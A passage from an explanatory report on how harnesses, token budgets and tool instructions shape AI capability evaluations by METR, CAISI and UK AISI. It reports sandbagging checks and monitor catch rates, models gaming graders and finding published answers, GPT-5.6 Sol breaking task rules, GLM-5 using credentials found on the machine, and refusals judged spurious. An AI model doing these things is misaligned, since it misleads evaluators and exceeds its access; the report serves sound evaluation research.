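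METR also depended on OpenAI for ordinary information about the model. It received early versions on 4 and 7 November, and OpenAI later confirmed the second as final. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Without the warning, METR might have published a score for a faulty set-up, and a better harness would not have prevented that.

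The interface to the model had no setting for requesting several alternative outputs at once, so METR's harness used more tokens for each action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever allowed, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

METR checked for deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, which OpenAI had made available. A monitoring model flagged seven runs, and METR's reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning that showed deliberate underperformance. METR considered its evidence weak, and part of it rested on OpenAI's assurance that training had not taught the model to hide its reasoning.

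OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions in response to their review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it.

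When an evaluator gets more access, readers can end up with less evidence to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers.

### Newer models

METR now lists Claude Code and Codex among the harnesses it may use in an evaluation. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up Codex (METR, 2026). The guide could have allowed a better comparison than the one with GPT-5, but METR did not publish a time horizon for the model in Codex, and cheating made its main measurement unreliable. The model exploited faults in the tests or broke the rules of a task more often than any other public model METR had tested in ReAct.

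GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. METR believes that a harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. Two harnesses could therefore produce very different horizons even if the model is equally capable in both.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), a study from outside METR, tested two newer models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 80 private coding tasks. Each model ran in its developer's agent software and in a neutral harness called deepagents. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's software than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. Both differences were well within the range of chance.

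The average for Opus 4.8 combined two opposite results. Anthropic's software was 9 points behind on 61 tasks in existing software projects but almost 24 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. If it holds up, large harness effects on different kinds of task could also cancel out in a single time horizon.

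Dickson also reports on a Shandong University study that tested directly whether models perform similarly in different harnesses. On 447 software repairs, two Qwen models did equally well in Claude Code and in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, within a margin of five points. This is stronger evidence of equal performance than METR's failure to find a difference, although neither model came from Anthropic. The researchers also ran a DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's own harness on 45 harder tasks and found no advantage.

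*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found models such as GPT-6 Astra able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well beyond the 20 hours that METR had considered too low for serious danger a year earlier, so an error from the harness could now matter more to a decision. Long tasks also depend more on how a harness shortens the conversation and keeps track of a plan, both of which Claude Code and Codex do differently from ReAct. The February comparison used models whose horizons were a few hours, so it doesn't show whether the developers' products have an advantage on week-long tasks.

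## US and UK institutes test rival laboratories' models with one harness

METR picked whichever of its harnesses seemed to suit each model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US institute that took part in the 2024 pilot, uses one basic agent to compare models from rival companies. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched US models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind. The harness is one possible reason for the disagreement.

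### How CAISI set up the test

CAISI used nine tests from five fields. Three of them test agents, and CAISI ran these with Inspect's standard ReAct agent. The first, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. The second is PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The third is SWE-bench Verified. The other six tests consist of questions or puzzles that need no agent.

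CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, including the temperature, the system prompt, the amount of reasoning and whether to keep that reasoning between steps. DeepSeek therefore did part of the adaptation through its documentation, while CAISI chose the agent and the budgets.

Every model had the same budget of 1 million "weighted tokens" for the hacking puzzles and PortBench, and 500,000 for SWE-bench. An agent harness sends the conversation back to the model at every step, so an ordinary total counts the same text many times. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese open-weight model, gives the weights as 100% for text the model writes, 23% for unique input, and 2% for total input, including repeats.

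Suppose an agent makes 50 requests averaging 50,000 input tokens, with 100,000 unique input tokens across all of them, and writes 40,000 tokens. The ordinary total is 2.54 million tokens, while the weighted total is 40,000 + 23,000 + 50,000 = 113,000. CAISI's limit of 500,000 weighted tokens therefore allows much more work than a limit of 500,000 ordinary tokens, though a model that reasons at length reaches it faster than one that mostly reads.

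### What the GPQA check could detect

To rule out errors in its set-up, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark where the model answers each multiple-choice science question in one response. A matching score is good evidence that the weights loaded correctly and the temperature and reasoning settings were right.

An agent run depends on software that GPQA doesn't use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes a new tool-call format with a special marker and XML tags. If CAISI's software had misread some of these calls, the GPQA score would not have changed.

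The model also keeps all of its earlier reasoning in a conversation with tools, but in an ordinary conversation it discards that reasoning whenever a new user message arrives. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that some harnesses, such as Terminus, deliver tool results as user messages and so may not trigger the mode that keeps reasoning. DeepSeek recommends versions of the model that do not reason for those harnesses. CAISI followed DeepSeek's settings for preserving reasoning, but a test with only one response cannot confirm that they worked.

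The scores for gpt-oss fell much further short on agent tasks than on GPQA, which shows that results on one kind of test can be a poor guide to results on the other.

Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent results would have been a better check, and CAISI had the data to attempt it. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* gives the developer's score on SWE-bench Verified as 80.6%, measured with DeepSeek's own harness, which had a command line, a file-editing tool and up to 500 steps. CAISI measured 73.6%, plus or minus 2.8. In a footnote, CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget.

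Low scores would not distort the comparison if every model lost the same amount. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than two points, from a reported 80.8% to 79%, while DeepSeek lost seven. With margins of error this wide, the five-point difference could be due to chance. However, scores from CAISI's agent tests have been much further below a developer's figure before. In December 2025, CAISI listed gpt-oss at 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, at least 18 points below what OpenAI had reported for either size of the model.

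### How large a harness fault would have to be

CAISI combines the test results into one score with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds. DeepSeek scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so by this formula Opus's odds on any given task are about three times DeepSeek's.

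If the two models were equally capable, a harness fault that explained the whole gap would have to cut DeepSeek's odds to about a third without affecting Opus.

| DeepSeek's chance without the fault | Odds | Odds cut to a third | Chance with the fault | Share of successful runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 75% | 1 in 6 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 50% | 1 in 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1/3 | 25% | 1 in 2 |
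| 25% | 1/3 | 1/9 | 10% | 3 in 5 |

That would be a severe fault, but harnesses have had effects this large. On Terminal-Bench 4, moving from OpenHands to PI also cut Claude Opus 5's odds to about a third. CAISI's result for gpt-oss implies slightly less than half the odds that OpenAI's figures do.

The separate test results make this explanation unlikely for DeepSeek.

| Test | Agent harness | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
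|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| PortBench | Yes | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | No | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | No | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics tests | No | 92–95% | 96–97% |

DeepSeek was 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, where an agent fault could not have affected the score. The agent tests cover only two of the five fields, which CAISI weights equally, so a fault could explain the full 199-point gap only if it cut DeepSeek's odds on those tests to well below a third of what they would otherwise have been.

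(The averages in the table differ by less than a factor of three in odds. Many tasks are nearly certain or nearly hopeless for both models, which makes a difference in ability look smaller in an average.)

A smaller fault could still change the estimate of how far behind DeepSeek is. The difference between the two models' losses on SWE-bench corresponds to roughly 50 points on CAISI's scale. By CAISI's account, DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Since GPT-5, US models had gained about 200 points by Opus 4.6 and 460 by GPT-5.5, or 33 to 58 points a month. A 50-point handicap would therefore add one to one and a half months to the lag. This estimate is rough, because DeepSeek may have lost more on PortBench or the hacking puzzles, for which it has published no scores of its own.

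CAISI's margins of error, 28 points for DeepSeek and 27 for Opus, cover only chance variation in the scores under the set-up it used, not this kind of error.

### The dispute over "eight months behind"

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly because they used different tests. DeepSeek chose the tests in its report, while CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results. CAISI's tests included PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2 whose questions are not public. DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on the answers to either, and its model did poorly on both. This supports CAISI's view that the tests DeepSeek chose overstate the model's ability.

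When the harness is in dispute, outsiders could rerun SWE-bench in DeepSeek's harness to see whether the score rises, but only CAISI can do this with PortBench, because that test is private.

The lag also depends on how CAISI combines the fields. DeepSeek led Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it in hacking, and a single ability score averages over that difference. A buyer who wants a model for mathematics would find no lag behind Opus. More generally, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard methods for estimating ability come from exams with many students and fewer questions, whereas AI evaluations have many tasks and few models (35 in CAISI's case).

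The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* made a political criticism, suggesting that CAISI, a US government body, probably has its own agenda. It cited an Artificial Analysis index in which the gap between US and Chinese models stays roughly constant, while CAISI's chart appears to show it widening. This is an objection to the trend, and a constant gap could still be eight months long.

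A British comparison partly supports CAISI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on 70 short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the simulated network attack "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and because a model that has enough hacking knowledge may still get stuck there through poor long-term planning.

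The British result does not rule out a harness problem either. UK AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and therefore probably underestimated them slightly. If both institutes' software handled DeepSeek's tool calls badly, their scores could agree and both be too low.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly in DeepSeek's own harness in Li and colleagues' tests. This is some evidence that unfamiliar harnesses weren't hiding a large part of its ability, although the tasks may have been too hard to reveal a moderate effect. Overall, the results suggest that V4 Pro was probably more than two months behind the best US models, but they don't justify treating eight months as a precise figure.

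### Kimi K3 and a shorter list of tests

The two institutes assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain further.

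As a result, Kimi's overall hacking score came from a single test, ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The other models' scores came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi's score a wider margin of error. The wider margin does not correct for the choice of test if Kimi is better or worse at this kind of attack than at others.

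| Model | ExploitBench score | Attacks that could run any code on the target | Average progress in "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | Not given | Step 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | Step 17 |
| Most capable models | Not given as one figure | 20 of 41 on average | Step 28.5 |

The same model's score can differ between reports. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9, on ExploitBench two weeks before the joint assessment, which reports 24% and does not explain the difference.

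Kimi also completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. This result is more reliable than the comparison with other models, because a harness fault can make a capable model fail but is very unlikely to make an incapable one complete all 32 steps. One success is enough to show that the model can attack a small, poorly defended network if someone gives it initial access. The 0 of 41 on ExploitBench is less conclusive, because better adaptation might have produced a success.

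The US developers also let the institutes test their models with external safeguards, such as filters, switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Only the developer of a closed model can provide that access. This affects the comparison with Kimi, but Kimi probably lost little from refusals, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### What UK AISI found about token budgets

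UK AISI's most detailed study of budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. Every model ran in the same ReAct harness. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary written by the model.

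The models could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one condition, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer was saved. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct. This is more generous than most exams, but an attacker often gets similar feedback because an attack either works or fails.

| Test | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
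|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard, medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software tests seem to conflict with UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same tests by about 25%. The results differ because they start from different budgets. The most generous published set-ups already allow most of those 10 million tokens or more, so the 25% gain comes mainly from raising unusually tight budgets. CAISI's 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench would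 be about 11 million ordinary tokens if the proportions matched those in the invented run above, so its limit may have lowered the models' scores there only slightly.

Scores on hacking tasks keep rising with larger token budgets. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on their private tasks with much larger budgets than usual. The 8% figure for UK AISI tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens comes from this experiment. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a full evaluation needs several runs of every task.

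Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. UK AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An institute that keeps its old token limit to compare models over time will underestimate how fast they are improving.

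McFadyen and colleagues attributed most of the progress between model generations to newer models solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. The newer models did not always need fewer tokens. UK AISI also found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Are equal budgets equal treatment?

A common limit affects two models equally if both have stopped improving before they reach it. If only one is still improving, the limit lowers only that model's score. A tight limit therefore lowers the newest models' scores the most, because they keep improving the longest. In a comparison between DeepSeek and newer US models, this would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is.

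To check whether the token budget affected its comparison, UK AISI repeated its hacking tests with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and with a fuller set of 96 tasks. DeepSeek and GLM still matched the same US models as before. The budget is therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's lag in hacking, and any unfairness would more probably come from tool formats, prompts or the agent.

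Models given the same limit may also use different amounts of it. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that several agents on PostTrainBench, which gives them ten hours to train another model, stopped after two to four hours, even though longer runs tended to score higher. Raising the limit would not help these agents unless the harness also prompted them to continue.

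Another option is to split the token budget among separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that dividing the same number of tokens among ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget lowered the scores of the three newest models. A fixed rule for spending the tokens would favour some models over others.

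The same number of tokens also costs very different amounts with different models. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI calculated that a 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. This ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the models are relative to each other, because extra spending helps only if the model can make progress. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on BOTS v1, a test of investigating security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek models. Agents often made the extra searches after missing the key piece of evidence.

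Equal budgets are therefore a reasonable rule for comparing models, provided that the evaluator reports scores across a wide range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. But they are a poor rule for deciding whether one model is dangerous, because each model should then have enough tokens for its score to stop rising, or as many as a plausible attacker could afford. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report it as a minimum.

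### The case for and against a reference harness

A reference harness makes large comparisons practical, since CAISI could not build and refine a separate harness for each of 35 models. A shared harness also limits the evaluator's influence over the result, which is valuable when a government tests a foreign rival's model. If CAISI had adapted its agent to each US and Chinese model, critics could reasonably have asked whether it tried equally hard with both countries' models.

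A simple harness may also be less likely to favour one developer's format. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model only a command line. The researchers chose it because it does not rely on particular companies' tool-call formats. But a simple harness does not suit every model equally. In an earlier test with mini-SWE-agent, gpt-oss kept making format errors.

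Developers use more than one harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later DeepSeek model, used DeepSeek's own harness for most coding tests and mini-SWE-agent where a test's official rules called for it. For one hacking test, it used Anthropic's Claude Code because of how Claude Code shortens long conversations. DeepSeek evidently thought a rival's product would help its model on that test. This is useful to an evaluator looking for the model's best performance, but a developer who can choose a harness for each test can also choose the one that gives the most flattering score.

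CAISI allows some adaptation. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from the developer that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without this prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also adjusted its ReAct agent for ExploitBench to match the test's official version. Both changes improved the fit while keeping the common framework, because CAISI recorded them and others can judge whether they were fair.

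The same approach could settle more of the DeepSeek dispute. CAISI could keep its ReAct scores for the ranking and also run DeepSeek in DeepSeek's harness and Opus in Claude Code on the same sample of SWE-bench and PortBench tasks. The eight-month estimate would need to change if DeepSeek gained much more than Opus on both tests, while similar gains would make the harness a poor explanation for the gap.

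## Models that must find and build their own tools

The agents that CAISI and UK AISI used gave each model a description of its tools. An evaluator can instead omit the description and test whether the model finds out for itself what is available on the machine. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such descriptions matter for agents that handle email, calendars and documents.

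### ClawsBench with and without instructions

ClawsBench uses imitation versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, so mistakes harm nobody. Twenty of its 44 tasks are ordinary office work, such as removing cancelled sessions from a calendar. The other 24 are safety tasks, in which the agent must avoid a harmful action, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider. Software compares the services' databases before and after each run. On a safety task, a harmful action brings the score below zero, doing nothing scores 0, and finishing the job without harm scores up to 1.

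Six models ran in OpenClaw, an agent harness that works with models from any developer. In the "off" condition, a model got the task and a command line but no instructions for the office services. The machine already had the programs for reaching them. In the "on" condition, the model got two kinds of support:

- Skill files listed each service's commands and required inputs, with longer reference pages that the model could open when it needed them.
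- A general prompt told the model that it was working on a user's Google and Slack accounts with command-line tools, and gave it ten rules. Five concerned safety, such as ignoring instructions hidden in a document. Five concerned finishing the work, such as processing every item instead of only the first few.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, off → on | Unsafe actions on safety tasks, off → on | Safety tasks completed safely, off → on |
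|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% → 63% | 0% → 23% | 0% → 50% |
| GLM-5 | 3% → 60% | 0% → 23% | 1% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% → 58% | 4% → 10% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 56% | 0% → 13% | 1% → 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% → 53% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% → 39% | 0% → 23% | 0% → 26% |

A model that never reaches the email account can't answer messages or leak them, so the "off" results alone would make Opus look both useless at office work and perfectly safe. Across the study's harnesses, 39–65% of unsupported runs ended within three steps, compared with 0.5–7% of supported ones. In one unsupported run, Flash-Lite replied that it was made for software development and had no access to email, although the email program was on the machine.

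The last column shows whether a model is careful or inactive. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely in 10% of its supported safety runs and finished 48% of them safely, so it was usually able to act and often did so properly. If a model has a rate of 0% for both unsafe actions and safe completions, that is evidence only that it did nothing.

The "on" results for safety also depend on what the support contained. With the skill files alone, GLM-5 acted unsafely in 29% of safety runs, and adding the general prompt with its safety rules lowered this to 23%. For Flash-Lite in Google's harness, Gemini CLI, the rate fell from 48% to 33%. Someone with bad intentions would keep the tool instructions and delete the safety rules. The rules could also backfire. Sonnet, running in Claude Code, read a note in an email about checking the legal review before changing any contracts, but treated it as one of the hidden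 instructions it should ignore and changed all five contracts.

### Lack of information or lack of ability

Li, Choe and colleagues call the unsupported scores an information floor rather than a capability floor. They mean that the models scored low because they had not been told about their tools, and could do much of the work once they had that information.

The strongest evidence comes from runs with either the general prompt or the skill files, but not both. The prompt names the programs for reaching the services but contains very little documentation. With the prompt alone, Sonnet's score rose from 0% to 58%, the same as with the skill files alone, and it scored no higher with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 62% with the prompt alone. Once these models knew that the tools existed, they could work out most of the rest. Flash-Lite needed more help and still completed less, scoring 26% with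 the prompt, 22% with the files and 39% with both.

The gains would probably be smaller on new tasks, because the researchers wrote the ten rules after studying 1,200 runs on 40 of the 44 tasks. They treat the improvement as an upper limit. But tuning the rules to these tasks is unlikely to explain most of a rise from zero, since a model that never finds the email program will fail at any email task.

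The harness also affected whether a model looked for tools. Without support, GPT-5.4 searched the machine for services and passwords in 80% of its runs in Codex, compared with 4% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw allows only a short list of commands by default, which may have discouraged searching. GPT-5.4 completed 30% of ordinary tasks without support in Codex and 1% in OpenClaw, while Opus completed 17% in Claude Code and none in OpenClaw. With support, the developers' harnesses were at most 6 points ahead of OpenClaw.

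GPT-5.4 also refused 39 runs in OpenClaw after seeing a warning that authentication was off, which was a feature of the imitation services. In Codex, it saw the same warning and continued. An evaluator following METR's guidelines would probably call the OpenClaw refusals spurious failures.

Very small models may need more than information. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran a model with about two billion parameters in three open-source harnesses. The model stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least ninety, and 31 of the 54 runs scored zero. In Mingbird, the harness they built for such models, it averaged 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.27 in the best of the others. Mingbird checks the working folder when the model signals that it has finished, and makes the model continue if something is missing.

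This resembles ClawsBench. In a separate experiment, however, writing the same instruction into the task did not make up for switching off most of those checks. Sonnet needed only to learn that it had tools, while the small models apparently also needed software to keep them working. That need is closer to a limit on the models themselves.

### Models that improve a harness

A capable model can also write the tools it lacks. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes how harness design has moved from manual work by engineers to automated searches for better prompts, and then to systems in which models rewrite the harness's code. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models could do this.

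Each model starts with a harness that has only a command line and a way to submit an answer. It gets 160 practice tasks in web search, office work and general assistance. In each round, it reads the records of failed runs, edits the harness's code and has the new version tested on the practice tasks. It has up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. The researchers then freeze the harness and test it on 448 other tasks. In the main experiment, a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, carries out all the tasks, so differences in the scores come from the harnesses.

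| Type of task | Bare harness | Best harness built by a model | Harnesses built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 46.5 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 46.7 |
| Office | 38.4 | 41.7 (MiniMax M3) | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max) | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came within about a point of the human engineers, but most of its gain came from writing fairly basic tools that the bare harness lacked, for searching the web and reading pages. Search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points it added. Scores on office work improved little, probably because that work requires specialised procedures that the models did not discover.

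The benchmark probably exaggerates how much a better harness helps on ordinary tests, because Huang and colleagues kept only tasks that had responded to harness quality in earlier trials. Those trials measured the response using harnesses from four models. Three of the four also took part in the main experiment, and they finished first, second and third. The selection may have favoured the kinds of change those models tend to make. Each model had only one full run, so small differences in the ranking could be due to chance.

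#### Carrying the gains over

The 448 final tasks were new to the models but came from the same five collections as the practice tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on Terminal-Bench, in which gains did not carry over to new tasks. Three models improved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to pick the best version, and then attempted 34 new ones. Their average score on the new tasks was 63.2% both before and after the harness changes.

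In another experiment, the models had no test results to learn from. Making five attempts and choosing the best answer raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the revised harness scored 67.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a short prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can do. Evo-Bench's starting harness lacked web tools, which left far more to repair.

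Huang and colleagues also describe their harnesses as transferable between models. Their experiment does not quite show this, because they repeated the whole process for each new model rather than moving a finished harness between models. The repeated runs raised every overall score. When GLM-5.2 built a harness for itself, its score rose from 38.0 to 48.4. But when Qwen3.7-Max built one for GLM-5.2, the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, even though the overall score rose. An evaluator who lets a model do the adapting still has to compare the new harness with the original on each kind of task.

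In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) took a finished harness that a coding agent had tuned on three sets of classification questions and used it on three others. With one attempt per question, the tuned harness helped slightly on two of the new sets. With 64 attempts, it solved fewer questions than the untuned harness on all three.

#### More reliable, or able to do more

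That study also distinguishes between a harness that helps a model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes and one that lets it solve new ones. On 100 legal questions, the tuned harness raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 25 points when the model had one attempt at each question. With 64 attempts, the gain was only 3 points, because the model had already solved 53 of the questions at least once with the original harness. For a danger that requires only one success, an evaluator could have learned nearly as much by repeating the test with the original harness.

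Repeating a test does not help when the harness keeps the model from reaching the information it needs. In another test, the harness searched for passages of text in two rounds before the model answered. For a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the original harness restated the question in the second round, and the model never reached the right passage in 128 attempts. The tuned harness instead searched for the name found in the first round, and the same model answered correctly 122 times out of 128. To an evaluator with only the original harness, those 128 attempts would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the model could not answer the question.

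#### Adapting during the test

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains when a model could change its set-up while playing the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. An agent has to discover each game's rules by playing. The model started with a well-made harness and could write notes, instructions and tools for itself. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could do this and 43.3 when it could not. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Opus scored 59.3 when it could change only its notes, so the tools and instructions mattered too. The games give constant feedback, which makes it easier for a model to tell whether a change has helped.

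*Self-Harness* (2026) reports more modest changes that also worked. A model edited its own harness and kept only the edits that did not lower its scores elsewhere. Results improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, although some edits may fix only failures specific to those benchmarks.

Building an agent from scratch is less reliable. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 12 or 24 hours to write an agent that would solve tasks in one of five fields. The average of three runs beat the human-built baseline in only 5 of 39 combinations of model and field, once by just 0.2 points. The three agents that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for software repairs solved 60%, 51% and 22% of the tasks. Some other agents scored zero because they ran out of time before saving the answers they had. A single low score from a model-built agent may therefore reflect one bad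 design decision.

### What a low score means

How much an unsupported score matters depends on who would set up the model in the situation that worries the evaluator. If the evaluator is worried about an AI system acting on its own, the system's ability to find and build tools is part of the danger. For example, an agent that had copied itself to an unfamiliar computer would have nobody to write it a skill file. Lu and colleagues add that a model able to build better agents could contribute to AI systems that improve themselves. Getting every tool connection working beforehand would remove part of what a test for these dangers should measure.

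The "off" condition in ClawsBench measures this ability poorly. Many of the models gave up without looking for tools, and GPT-5.4 searched far more often when it ran in Codex. A few unsupported runs went further. GLM-5 found Slack's address and access key in the machine's settings and used them to post messages. Opus, in Claude Code, installed a software library, wrote its own calendar scripts and got full marks. In a fairer test of self-adaptation, evaluators would tell the model that finding the tools is part of the job and give it time to recover from errors. They would also run the test several times, because a model that stops after three steps could be failing on purpose.

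A low unsupported score provides little reassurance about misuse. The general prompt in ClawsBench is only a few pages long, and a person with ordinary technical skill could write the parts that describe the tools. Not every attacker needs that skill, because some can copy files that others have written. Li, Choe and colleagues cite an audit of more than 31,000 skill files that people had already shared. AISI's *Incident Report* gives a similar reason for testing hacking ability with internet access and some safety filters off: the conditions should match what a capable human attacker could arrange.

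Whoever adapts a model can also use another model to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol built its harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Sol's share of the work cost more than $500. GLM-5.2 achieved most of the same gain for under $40. A model's inability to set itself up is therefore a weak barrier when stronger models are for sale, unless those models refuse to help. The office tasks are a partial exception, because no model matched the human engineers on them. If a dangerous task depends on similarly specialised procedures, the evaluator still needs an expert to find out what the model can do.

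Evaluators should therefore judge misuse by the supported score. To judge autonomy, they need both scores, because the unsupported one shows what the model achieves alone and the supported one shows whether its difficulty was with the set-up or the task.

### When open tools lead to published answers

A model that can search for missing tools can also find things the evaluator did not mean to provide. The earlier cases, in which o3 and GPT-5 found published solutions to Cybench puzzles, come from a wider search of CAISI's test records in late 2025. CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model uses information it would not have in the real situation. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring software without doing the intended task.

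| Test | What the models did | Successful cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Looked up a newer version of the code, which contained the repair | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Produced the required effect on a server without using the intended flaw | Several models, on several tasks |

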